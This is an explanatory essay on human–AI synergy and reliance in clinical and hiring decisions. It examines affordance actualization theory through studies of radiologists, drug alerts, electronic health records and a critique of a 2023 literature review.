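# Human–AI synergy in decision-making and affordance actualization theory: claims and evidence

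## What do synergy, reliance and affordance mean?

Human–AI synergy occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system working on the same decision do better together than the better of the two would have done alone. Many papers call this complementarity. Affordance actualization theory comes from information systems research, which studies what happens when organisations take up computer technology. It holds that a technology offers people possibilities for action (affordances), and that results depend on what people do with them. In a 2023 review, Bao, Gong and Yang applied the theory to decisions that people make with AI advice.

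*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which twelve radiologists in Italy made diagnoses from knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. For each scan, the radiologist recorded a first diagnosis, saw the AI's reading, then kept or changed the diagnosis and recorded a final one.

In this procedure, the radiologists' first diagnoses were right 76% of the time, the AI's readings 80%, and the final diagnoses, made by people who had seen the advice, 77%.

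### Two standards of comparison

The AI's advice helped the radiologists slightly. Over 1,548 decisions, they made a net 15 more correct diagnoses with the advice than without it, but 46 fewer than the AI made alone. A hospital that cared only about the number of correct diagnoses, and was free to choose, would have done better to use the AI's readings alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation from synergy. Human augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone, while synergy means that the pair performs better than either does alone. If P, A and T are the accuracy of the person, the AI and the two together, augmentation requires T > P and synergy requires T > max(P, A). Synergy therefore always involves augmentation, but augmentation can easily occur without synergy.

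| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Human augmentation | Synergy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | yes | no | Campagner and colleagues |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | yes | yes | Campagner and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes | Vaccaro and colleagues |

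In the hotel review task, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, but the AI alone was 73% accurate. The pair therefore did better than the human but worse than the AI. A paper that reported only the first two numbers could fairly present the tool as a great success. In the bird task, which used the same experimental design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI, the pair did better than either the human or the AI alone.

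The right standard depends on whether full automation is an option. Augmentation is the natural standard where law, ethics or safety rules it out, as is often the case in medicine. If a doctor must sign the diagnosis, the relevant comparison is between the doctor with the tool and the doctor without it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where automation is a real option, most people who praise human–AI teams tacitly assume synergy, since otherwise one would use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. In the newest pooled results, from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combinations on average meet the standard for augmentation by beating people alone, but not the standard for synergy, because they fall short of the better of the two.

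Whether a result meets either standard depends on which measure is used. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports how well three radiologists detected a bowel obstruction in children on abdominal X-rays, with and without AI. Their sensitivity, the share of sick children they correctly flagged, was 49.7% alone and 47.6% with AI, while the AI alone scored 81.7%, so this measure shows neither synergy nor augmentation. Their specificity, the share of healthy children they correctly cleared, rose from 77.1% alone to 93% with AI, while the AI alone scored 81.7%, so this measure shows synergy for the same doctors and X-rays. That gain is less reassuring if a missed obstruction is considered worse than a false alarm.

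Synergy is also a relative measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve it just by performing less badly together than either does alone. Synergy can be judged only once the right answers are known, so a radiologist trying to settle a disagreement over a scan cannot check whether it is occurring.

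### Relying too much and too little

The three scores measure how well the knee radiologists did, but explaining why requires more than the scores, which give little insight into individual decisions. Each decision has a reliance pattern, three digits that show, in order, whether the radiologist's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 011 means that the radiologist was wrong at first, saw correct advice and made the right final decision.

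Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, above all when one's own judgement was right. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right and keeping one's own wrong judgement. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These definitions sound settled, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found competing ways of applying them. An older approach looks only at the advice and the final decision. A newer one also looks at the first judgement, and counts only the cases in which the person and the AI began by disagreeing. Here is what each approach makes of the knee data:

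| Pattern | Decisions | Counting advice and final decision only | Counting the first judgement too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 82 | over-reliance | not counted |
| 001 | 1 | appropriate | not counted |
| 010 | 238 | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| 011 | 46 | appropriate | appropriate |
| 100 | 21 | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| 101 | 202 | appropriate | appropriate |
| 110 | 11 | under-reliance | not counted |
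| 111 | 947 | appropriate | not counted |

The older count finds 103 cases of over-reliance and the newer one 21. The whole difference is the 82 decisions in which the radiologist and the AI were both wrong from the start and the final diagnosis was wrong too. Did those radiologists follow the AI? They may have ignored it completely. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) puts the general point, one cannot infer reliance when the first decision and the advice already agree. The newer count is the better one for this reason, and it has a practical price: an experiment must make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. (A third school, which Raees and Papangelis also describe, labels the pattern 011 "beneficial over-reliance". In the terms used here that is plain appropriate reliance, and a reader who meets the phrase elsewhere should not take it for a fault.)

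The newer way of counting shows that the knee radiologists seldom changed their minds, whether or not the AI was right. They were wrong and the AI was right on 284 scans, and they switched to the AI's answer on 46 of them. They were right and the AI was wrong on 223, and they kept their own answer on 202. Because they seldom switched in either case, the 202 scans are weak evidence of good judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. For these radiologists, that was 67 of 507 disagreements, or 13%.

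The seven orthopaedists who read the spinal X-rays, by contrast, accepted 38 of the 47 pieces of advice that could have corrected them and only 5 of the 50 that could have misled them. The group and the number of disagreements are small, but the result illustrates what appropriate reliance is supposed to be: the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A high level of reliance is not enough, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate AI will score well without making that distinction.

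Trust is easy to confuse with reliance, but trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and reliance is behaviour. A doctor may distrust a system and follow it anyway because the clinic is busy. When people estimate a quantity, such as a price or a dose, they can move part of the way towards the advice. Some researchers measure this with the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. This weight does not measure whether the person was right to move.

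### A person who weighs advice, and a formula that merges two answers

Another way to combine a radiologist and an AI is to have each read the scan without seeing the other's answer, then apply a rule fixed in advance to produce the final diagnosis. The rule might report a lesion only if both report one, or if either does. Campagner and colleagues examine rules of this sort, and some are useful. For example, requiring both to report a lesion reduces false alarms, so it can outperform the radiologist alone when the disease is rare. For numerical predictions, the rule might be to average the two answers.

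A radiologist who sees the AI's advice can give it more weight for one patient than for another, for reasons that nobody wrote into a rule. She can look at the scan again and may notice that the image is blurred just where the AI reported a tear, or she may remember that the system does badly on knees that have had surgery. Unlike a formula, she can also be tired, proud or in a hurry.

If a formula that merges a doctor's answers with an AI's outperforms both, the two sets of answers together contained enough information for synergy, but a doctor who sees the AI's answer may not use that information. Most experiments study people in the doctor's position. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

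### Where the idea of an affordance comes from

The knee radiologists had correct advice 284 times when they needed it, but mostly did not use it. Before they acted on it, the advice was to them what information systems researchers call an affordance.

The word "affordance" comes from the study of animals and their surroundings. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James J. Gibson formed the noun from the verb "to afford" to name what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Firm, level ground affords standing to a person. The surface of a pond affords standing to a water bug but not to a person. Size matters too, since a five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand but a ten-inch cube does not.

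Stairs afford climbing only relative to the size of a person's legs, so a toddler may be unable to climb a flight that an adult climbs easily. Warren, in *Perceiving affordances*, tested this by varying step height in relation to leg length, using a biomechanical model to predict where people would see the boundary between climbable and unclimbable. Climbability is a relation between the stairs and the climber rather than a property of either alone, so it changes when either changes.

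An affordance also exists before anyone uses it, even if no one notices it. Pan's (2026) review, *Affordances Theory*, gives the example of a hidden door in a panelled wall, which offers a way through even to people who don't know it is there. People can also perceive an affordance that isn't there. Gibson describes a man who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it.

The concept of affordance entered research on information technology through a dispute about how much a technology determines what people do with it. In *A Foundation for the Study of IT Effects*, Markus and Silver (2008) wanted to describe what a system contributes to the consequences of its use, alongside other influences. They proposed separating the technical object from its symbolic expressions (roughly, what it communicates to its users) and from its functional affordances, by which they meant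 the possibilities for "goal-oriented action" that the object gives to "specified user groups".

The phrase "specified user groups" keeps Gibson's idea that affordances are relative to the user. The same AI reading of a knee scan affords a second opinion to a radiologist, who can check it against the image, but very little of one to the patient. A strict follower of Gibson might say that "goal-oriented" is a larger change than it looks, since for Gibson an affordance stays the same when the observer's needs change. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone with no letter to post. The two views are compatible if goals settle which possibilities are worth naming, while the possibilities themselves persist when nobody is pursuing the goal. But the newer definition does bring in purposes, along with the organisation that sets many of them.

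Affordances constrain people as well as enable them, because an object that makes some actions possible does not support others. If a system displays only a diagnosis, a radiologist can agree or disagree with it, but she cannot see which part of the image produced it or ask how often the system errs on similar scans.

Gibson's phrase "for good or ill" fits the knee experiment. The advice offered a chance to correct a mistake on 284 scans and a chance to make one on 223, and the two cases looked alike on screen. Strong, Johnson and colleagues, who studied electronic health records in a medical group, distinguish the possibility from the actions that realise it, which they call actualization. Research on reliance and research on affordances both still have to explain what must happen between having useful advice available and deciding better.

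## How does affordance actualization theory explain what a technology achieves?

Strong, Volkoff and colleagues (2014) drew the distinction between a possibility and the actions that realise it from a study of one medical group, reported in *A Theory of Organization-EHR Affordance Actualization*. The group had about 250 physicians and 1,500 other employees at 25 clinics in the north-eastern United States. It was introducing an electronic health record (EHR), a system that holds patients' charts and that staff use to order tests, prescribe drugs and message one another. Earlier phases had given staff read-only access and then messaging. The phase under study began in March 2007 and put computers in the exam rooms, where physicians now had to enter data and orders themselves.

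The study draws mainly on 110 interviews, 30 held shortly before the computers arrived in the exam rooms, 30 about six weeks after and 50 a year after. Alongside each physician, the researchers interviewed a practice manager, a nurse, a medical assistant and a clerical worker. For the last round, they added four clinics where people had begun to use the system in unexpected ways. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build concepts from recurring themes in what people tell them. Because they developed the theory from this case, the case cannot also count as a test of it. Two of the authors were physicians at the group, and one of them had helped to select the system, which gave the team good access but also some personal interest in the findings.

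### What the existing theories did not fit

The researchers began with a general interest in how such systems change organisations and no particular theory. In the interviews, people talked about what they were trying to get done and whether the system helped or hindered them, but seldom about its features. Before the exam-room computers came, one physician looked forward to sending a patient to a specialist the same afternoon with all the information already there. People at different clinics also used the same features in different ways, and using a feature did not reliably bring the same result.

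Earlier theories had trouble explaining what a technology achieves. Researchers who followed adaptive structuration theory studied how people "appropriate" a system's features, and whether they do so in the spirit the designers intended. *A Theory of Clinic-EHR Affordance Actualization* (Strong, Volkoff and colleagues, 2009), an early version of the affordance actualization work, dropped the idea of faithful use because people can use a system faithfully and get no benefit from it. Other theorists held that a technology has no properties apart from its use, which leaves no separate system to examine or redesign. Studies that simply compared clinics before and after a new record system mostly found small benefits or none, which Strong and colleagues attributed partly to treating the whole system as one undifferentiated intervention.

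Instead, they adapted the concept of an affordance to organisations. They define it as "the potential for behaviors associated with achieving an immediate concrete outcome", "arising from the relation between an artifact and a goal-oriented actor or actors". Markus and Silver had already included the goal in the concept. The new element is the immediate concrete outcome, a specific, expected result that people regard as useful for some larger aim. Actualization is what people do with the technology to turn affordances into such outcomes in support of the organisation's goals.

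### From a possibility to a result

Visit notes show how the process runs. Before the new system, physicians commonly dictated their notes, and a transcription service typed them up.

The process starts with a technology and a person who has a goal. Here the technology is a shared database with data-entry forms, and the person is a physician who can type and wants her colleagues to know what she found. Even before she enters any data, the relation between them creates an affordance, which is the possibility of capturing patient data in digital form.

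Then she acts by typing the note into the system. The immediate concrete outcome is a digital note that others can read right away. One nurse described taking a call from a patient who had seen a specialist the day before, and using the specialist's note to solve the problem. A dictated note would first have gone to the transcription service and then back to the physician for approval, which busy physicians often put off.

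The group's goals were, in order of priority, better clinical quality, lower costs, more satisfied patients and more productive staff. A single typed note achieves none of these, but notes from many physicians may add up to a complete archive, which may then improve care.

Lastly, people see what their actions have produced and adjust, which can change any earlier step. Physicians who typed slowly asked for more training, which changed the person. Others built templates (ready-made notes with gaps to fill in), which changed the technology. Managers assigned some physicians a medical assistant to type for them, and later bought speech-to-text software.

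Identifying an intermediate outcome between the action and the goal is useful because a manager can check whether notes are reaching the database long before she can tell whether patients are healthier. If care doesn't improve, she can also look for the step that failed, for example by checking whether staff aren't typing notes or aren't reading them.

People in different roles can see different affordances in the same feature. Strong and colleagues described this in 2009 for the system's audit trail, a log of who had done what and when. Physicians saw a way to make sure that their orders for patient care were carried out. Nurses saw a way to show that they had carried out an order exactly and were not to blame if something went wrong. Practice managers saw a way to find faults in the clinic's routines. These differences are a good reason to describe technology by its affordances as well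 as by its features.

### Why people with the same system got different results

Strong and colleagues call actualization an individual "journey" because people progressed at different speeds, met different obstacles and did not all reach the same outcome. They attribute these differences to three factors.

A person's abilities and preferences are one influence on how they actualize a technology's affordances. One physician who had always hated dictating was delighted to stop. Another still dictated a great deal after six weeks because they had not found a comfortable rhythm with the keyboard.

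The system's features also mattered. Its vocabulary lacked some ordinary medical terms, so physicians had to guess what a programmer might have called a common blood test. Only one person could have a patient's chart open at a time. Templates suited a fairly healthy patient with one complaint, but a patient who came about back pain and then mentioned a rash, heartburn and migraines needed a template for each. One physician was still dictating after a year for this reason. Templates could save time for the physician writing a note but make the record less useful to colleagues, who sometimes could not tell which details mattered in notes assembled from many templates.

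The third factor is the work environment. Some clinics were keen to try new ways of working, while others accepted the system as it was. Managers changed this factor directly. During the first week of using the system in the exam rooms, physicians each had their own trainer and saw half the usual number of patients. When managers saw that the system was adding an hour or more to physicians' days, they set up a task force to move some of the physicians' work to other staff.

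According to the theory, the first two factors, a physician's skills and the system's features, create the affordance and also make it easier or harder to actualize. The work environment mostly affects how easy it is to actualize. This makes it hard to distinguish a missing affordance from one that isn't actualized. If a physician types so badly that she never enters a note, one could say that she lacks the affordance or that she has it and fails to actualize it, and the interviews alone are not enough to decide which.

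### Consistency, extent and alignment

An organisation gets little from one person's success, so the theory needs to explain how individual results add up. Strong and colleagues propose three measures.

Consistency concerns whether people's actions work together or get in each other's way. Practice managers tried to standardize the tasks of medical assistants so that any assistant could stand in for any other, but some physicians asked their assistants to adapt to each physician's style of working. These conflicting instructions left the group with less standardization. Actions can differ and still be consistent. One physician can type, another can use an assistant as a scribe, and a third can dictate to speech-to-text software, and all of them produce digital notes.

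Extent is how far actualization goes towards the outcome the organisation wants. Many physicians typed some of their notes, usually the simple ones, but few gave up dictation entirely, so the group had to keep paying for transcription until it bought the speech-to-text software. In their earlier version, Strong and colleagues noted that the older physicians, who tended to have the weakest computer skills, were also more likely to have patients with complicated problems, whose notes took longest to type.

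Alignment is how well individual actions support the organisation's goals. Some physicians messaged tasks to a nurse they knew because they trusted her to do them to their standard. Managers wanted them to message the nursing pool, a shared inbox from which any free nurse could take a task, so that the work would get done no matter who was away.

The last example is less clear-cut because the physicians were pursuing quality, the group's first priority, even though they failed to support another of its aims, the efficient use of staff. Alignment therefore depends on which goal is considered and who decides. In 2009 the team had reported no clear misalignment, partly because they could not easily distinguish a good reason for keeping an old habit from mere reluctance to change.

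The paper also gives no scale or threshold for any of the three measures, which the authors present as something for managers and researchers to develop. For instance, they suggest asking whether an organisation does better to increase extent quickly or to go slowly and keep people consistent. The measures help an observer describe what went wrong, but they cannot yet be used to predict how much consistency is enough.

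### Why some affordances have to wait for others

The researchers identified eight affordances in the group's use of the system, and people did not actualize them all at once.

| Affordance | What people do to actualize it | When this happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capturing and archiving digital data about patients | Enter data and notes in the system | Mostly in the first two months |
| 2. Accessing and using patient information from anywhere | Look up the relevant data for each patient | Mostly in the first two months |
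| 3. Coordinating care across sites and providers | Send messages through the system instead of phoning | Grew out of early use |
| 4. Standardizing data, processes and roles | Use templates and follow standard procedures | Later |
| 5. Monitoring operations | Check task lists and the audit trail, and act on them | Later, for some physicians only after a year |
| 6. Substituting professionals for each other | Send requests to a shared pool | Grew out of early use |
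| 7. Incorporating rich information into clinical decision making | Consult alerts and recommendations when deciding | Later |
| 8. Shifting work across roles | Follow templates that contain another role's decision rules | Later |

The order of the affordances depends partly on the data. A test result must be entered before anyone can look it up, so looking up results requires entering them first. Strong and colleagues call this a strong dependency. In a weaker one, the earlier step helps but is not essential. For example, if physicians send their requests to individual nurses, the clinic can still replace an absent nurse, but with more trouble and delay. Their affordance dependency diagram shows these links. In it, standardizing makes several of the later affordances easier, although most of them do not strictly need it.

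The order also reflects learning. Physicians first used templates to enter data quickly. As they came to understand the system better, they saw that templates could also standardize routine work. Some nurses then wrote templates containing a particular physician's usual treatment for a common complaint. These let a nurse handle a simple urinary infection over the phone and leave the physician only to sign, which shifted work from physicians to nurses. The template feature had been available from the start, but people needed experience with it before they could see or use what it offered. The authors suggest that better training might shorten this kind of delay, whereas a dependency on missing data would be hard to remove.

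Much of the same team later turned the dependency on data into an equation. Langarudi, Strong and colleagues, in *Dynamics of EHR Implementations*, built a computer simulation of a clinic from the same case, in which the use of digital data in everyday practice is

U = ∛(D × T × C)

D is the adequacy of the captured data, T is the adequacy of the time physicians spend using them, and C is physicians' willingness to go along with the system. Because the formula multiplies the three, U is zero if any one of them is zero, however high the others are.

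In the basic version of the simulation, U never rose above about 0.06 out of 1. The simulated physicians were paid for each patient they saw, so their income fell when the record system took up their time, and they drifted back to their old routines. The team ran the model 1,000 times with different settings for the things a manager might control. None of these settings solved the problem, but changing how physicians were paid did. This fits the idea of alignment well, since the simulated physicians kept up the new way of working only when it did not reduce their income. The support is weak, though, because the modellers chose the relationships in the model themselves and had not compared the results with historical data.

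### Computer advice as an affordance

Affordance 7 is the closest of the eight to the AI advice that Bao, Gong and Yang later considered. The system uses a patient's data to generate alerts, such as a warning about a drug, and provides links to clinical references. Strong and colleagues cover this affordance only in a table row with a single quotation, and they suggest further study of the more advanced affordances. But the row contains enough to follow the whole chain.

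Suppose a physician is about to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts with some antibiotics. The system can warn the physician only if someone has recorded the warfarin, so affordance 7 depends on affordance 1. This was an obstacle at the clinics. The group had loaded at least two years of history into each record, but the medication lists needed correcting, and one physician trying to fix them between appointments could not keep up.

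If the data are available, the relation between the alert and the physician makes it possible to take the interaction into account. The paper adds the condition that the physician must know how to use alerts to add to her expertise "without being overwhelmed". She acts on this possibility by consulting the alert as she makes the decision. The immediate concrete outcome is a decision informed by the patient's data and by outside knowledge. The further goals are better care, less liability for mistakes and cheaper drug choices. As feedback, she might learn which alerts deserve attention or ask for the useless ones to be removed.

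The paper's example of the outcome falls slightly short of this. A year after the start, a physician said that the system was giving the tests needed for a diagnosis. The quotation describes advice appearing on a screen, but it doesn't establish whether the physician ordered different tests as a result.

The condition about being overwhelmed has proved hard to meet. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at one American hospital in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug. The reason clinicians selected most often for overriding was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions, but physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often picked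 a meaningless reason to get past the alert. A log of these reasons would therefore greatly overstate how often clinicians had consulted the advice.

The theory explains failures of this sort well because it separates having an affordance from acting on it. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) provide another example in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in Massachusetts primary care between 2009 and 2011. In 121 of the cases where overriding an alert was reasonable, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as the system recommended, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. In the theory's terms, the clinicians in the other 78 cases had the affordance and perhaps consulted the advice, but did not take the action that would have made it useful.

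### No measure of being right

The chain for affordance 7 does not include whether the alert or the physician's decision was correct. Consulting an alert counts as actualization either way. Consistency, extent and alignment do not measure correctness either, since a group of physicians could all consult their alerts at every opportunity, to give better care, and still be misled. Langarudi and colleagues also leave correctness out of their simulation. They track how much data people record and use, and assume that the record system improves care by reducing errors.

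How much this matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate, in a system whose managers had already removed many false alarms. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure may not hold for other clinicians. In this sample, counting every override as a failure to actualize the affordance would have been wrong about two times in three.

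A study from an emergency department in Seoul comes closer to filling this gap. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed patients' records and judged separately whether each of 382 medication alerts was appropriate and whether the physician had responded appropriately. Most of the cases can be described as reliance patterns, because the physician's original order is a first judgement, the alert is advice against it, and the order that stands is the final decision.

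| What happened | Reliance pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The alert was wrong and the physician kept a sound order | 101 | 340 |
| The alert was right and the physician changed the order | 011 | 13 |
| The alert was right and the physician kept a faulty order | 010 | 15 |
| The alert was wrong and the physician changed a sound order | 100 | 8 |
| The reviewers could not judge the response | – | 6 |

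The physicians responded appropriately in 92% of cases even though they ignored 93% of these alerts, which looks like a very low extent of actualization. Ignoring an alert was usually appropriate because only 28 of the 382 alerts were right. When the alert was right, the physicians changed their order in fewer than half of cases. The researchers had deliberately sampled alerts that physicians often overrode, so the share of wrong alerts is probably higher than in the system as a whole. The example still shows that people can make good decisions while ignoring almost all the advice they receive. A physician who obeyed every alert in this sample would have actualized the affordance fully, but would have followed bad advice more than nine times in ten.

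Affordance actualization theory has no procedure for determining whether an alert was right, which one must know to judge whether following it served the patient. It is easier to observe whether a physician has typed a note or messaged the nursing pool. Alignment can fairly be read as covering the patient's benefit, since high-quality care is one of the goals attached to affordance 7 and changing a sound prescription does not serve that goal. But assessing alignment in this sense still requires knowing whether the alert was right. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each alert and check them against the patient's chart. Even then, the reviewers' independent judgements of which responses were appropriate agreed only modestly, and they had to settle the differences by discussion.

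## What does the theory claim about people deciding with AI?

In *A Literature Review of Human–AI Synergy in Decision Making*, Bao, Gong and Yang (2023) applied affordance actualization theory to decisions that people make with AI. They used the theory to sort other researchers' studies and ran no experiment of their own.

"Synergy" is used loosely here, for almost any joint work between people and AI. A study could qualify without comparing the pair with either member alone. One such study measured whether visitors to a campus trusted and enjoyed a humanoid robot that gave them directions. Synergy in the strict sense is only one possible result of such work.

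### How the authors chose and sorted the studies

Bao and colleagues searched Web of Science, Scopus, Business Source Complete and ProQuest for peer-reviewed papers from 2013 to 2023. They paired terms such as "human-AI collaboration" with terms such as "decision-making" and "performance", and found 2,161 records. They removed duplicates and papers they could not obtain in full, which left 1,163. After reading titles and abstracts and following citations in both directions, they kept 47 papers and coded the main findings of each by theme.

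The reporting has some slips. The method section gives 47 papers and the findings section 42, and the authors don't explain the difference. The table of studies has 47 rows, but the first cites a standard AI textbook as a study of hiring and firing. Four rows concern games, which the authors had said they would exclude. In 13 rows the AI is a robot, and some of these robots clear tables or help to sort laundry.

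A bigger problem for judging synergy is that the table mostly names what each study measured, such as "team performance", and omits whether it went up or down. The review pooled no effect sizes. It also excluded studies that dealt only with system design, partly because these tend to be quantitative, which is an odd reason because whether a pair does better is itself a quantitative question. The review is good evidence of what researchers had been studying by mid-2023, but it cannot establish how often a person with AI outperforms either one alone, or by how much. Its conclusion that the findings are evidence of AI's positive effects on decisions therefore goes too far.

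### The framework applied to one hiring decision

Suppose a personnel officer has to choose among 300 applicants for a warehouse manager job with the help of an AI system.

The framework starts with four affordances. The first is collecting and updating information automatically. The system gathers the applications and may also record which job adverts each applicant clicked on and how long they spent on each. The second is processing and analysing information, for instance by extracting qualifications from CVs or transcribing interviews. The third is predicting and assisting with the decision. The system gives the officer a score for how well each applicant is likely to do. The last is providing explanations, such as a list of what raised or lowered a score. Bao and colleagues call collecting information foundational and treat prediction as an addition to it. A clinic, for example, must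 record a patient's drugs before a system can warn about them.

The theory then describes three patterns of joint work, which depend on how uncertain the task is. Checking which applicants hold a forklift licence involves little uncertainty, so the work is AI-centred. The AI can learn the company's existing rule and apply it, and communication runs one way. Predicting who will manage people well is less certain and needs a more complicated model, which the officer may not understand. The officer's own weaknesses, such as sticking to a first impression or deciding under pressure, also matter more. Work on such tasks is human-centred, and its main concern is to make the AI understandable to the person using it. One of the most uncertain tasks might be choosing between two finalists for a post that nobody has held before. For such tasks, the framework calls for a synergy-centred pattern, in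 which the AI handles the data and the officer contributes intuition, experience and lessons from other kinds of work.

The joint work leads to four kinds of outcome: decision performance, trust, transparency, and a broad category of "cognitive perspectives", which includes comfort, enjoyment and willingness to use the system again. According to the theory, these are immediate concrete outcomes, which should help the officer reach the final decision.

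Finally, the outcomes feed back into the affordances. A year later the company knows how the new manager has done, and the officer may give the scores more or less weight. Bao and colleagues say little about how this would work. Hiring is a hard case because the company never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, so an officer who turned down good people on bad advice gets no sign of the mistake.

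### What the framework leaves out of the theory

Strong and colleagues defined an affordance as a relation between a technology and a person with a goal. Bao and colleagues repeat the idea, but then describe their first affordance as AI's "capacity for automated information collection and updating". That capacity belongs to the system and is the same for every user, so the four affordances are closer to a list of functions. For example, a list of reasons for a low score lets a recruiter check the system and lets a rejected applicant contest the result, yet both people would get the same four affordances.

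The theory also does not determine the list. Melville and colleagues also used affordance theory to classify what intelligent machines make possible, but they arrived at a different list of four groups: expansive decision making, creativity automation, relationships with humans, and teamwork between machines.

The framework's larger omission concerns actualization. The three patterns fill that role, but they mostly describe what researchers and designers focus on at each level of uncertainty. They do not describe what the personnel officer does when a score contradicts her own view, which is where over-reliance and under-reliance arise.

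Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or estimate bone age. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Radiologists in only one department consistently worked the results into their final judgements, by developing habits of questioning the AI and relating its results to what they knew. These habits are actualization in the full sense. The study also complicates the idea that uncertainty is a fixed property of a task, since the AI's advice added to the radiologists' uncertainty.

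The framework sorts decisions by uncertainty but has no way to measure it. Bao and colleagues took the idea of sorting decisions this way from Jarrahi (2018), who argues in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* that people and AI have complementary strengths in decisions marked by uncertainty, complexity and equivocality. Bao and colleagues reduce these three qualities to a single scale. Without such a measure, they cite a study of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays when discussing tasks of low uncertainty, then name medical diagnosis as an example of high uncertainty. This is partly because they keep people in charge of some decisions for legal and ethical reasons, which can apply however certain the answer is. Xiong, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making*, another of their sources, still list the question of who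 should do which task as open.

### Less bias and more explanation

Bao and colleagues state several times that AI makes decisions less biased. They argue that people reason from intuition while AI analyses data objectively, and that an AI interviewer therefore ensures a "standardized and unbiased evaluation" of candidates. For the claim that outcomes become fairer, they cite a research agenda on digital health that is not one of their 47 papers. One of the 47, a comparison of cases at Scandinavian companies, includes "less-biased decisions" among its outcomes, but Bao and colleagues give no figures from it.

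A standardized evaluation can still be biased. If the warehouse company has mostly promoted men and trains its system on those promotions, the system may mark every woman down in the same way. The personnel officer's fairness might vary from day to day, and the system would remove that variation but keep the preference in the data. The NSTC Committee on Technology, a White House body, warned in 2016, in a passage on criminal justice, that AI might introduce bias because of deficiencies in the data. Bao and colleagues accept this point in their discussion, which mentions biases embedded in algorithms as a possible cause of bad decisions, so the earlier claim is best read as a hope about well-built systems.

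Their evidence on explanations is broader. The studies they cite tried many kinds, including statements of the AI's confidence, similar past examples, lists of the most important features, and explanations by touch. They conclude that these studies "verified the effectiveness" of explaining, but add that too much communication may overload people and make them perform worse.

"Effectiveness" covers several results here, because some studies measured accuracy and others measured whether people understood or trusted the system. An explanation can lead the officer to trust a score that is wrong. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* is one of the 47 papers, and the problem in its title applies to much of what the framework counts as an outcome.

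### The lymph-node example

Bao and colleagues give an example from cancer detection. They write that AI can help people analyse images of lymph-node cells, with better results than either achieves alone. Their source is *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), which is also outside the 47.

Wang and colleagues built their system for a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The system divided each slide image into small patches, estimated how likely each patch was to contain a tumour, assembled the estimates into a map and converted the map into one score for the slide. The researchers trained it on 270 slides, and the competition's organisers tested it on another 130.

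The organisers also had one pathologist examine the test slides without seeing the AI's output. The team then combined the two sets of predictions, by a method that they do not describe. According to Wang and colleagues, this statistical merger worked because the AI and the pathologist tended to make different errors. But no one in this comparison received advice, considered it or changed a diagnosis because of it, so it is a poor illustration of a theory about what people do with technology.

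Others also changed the meaning of the numbers when they repeated them. The team measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Who reported it | AI alone | Pathologist alone | Combined | Name for the figure |
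|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.925 | 0.966 | 0.995 | AUC |
| NSTC Committee on Technology | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | error rate |

Wang and colleagues started this by subtracting the AUC from 1 and calling the result an error rate, which gave them a fall in human error of about 85%. Harvard Medical School's news item *Better Together* then presented the same results as 92%, 96% and 99.5% accuracy. But 1 minus the AUC is the share of pairs that the scores put in the wrong order, which does not determine how many diagnoses are wrong. A pathologist could rank every slide perfectly and still miss half the tumours by setting the threshold for reporting cancer too high.

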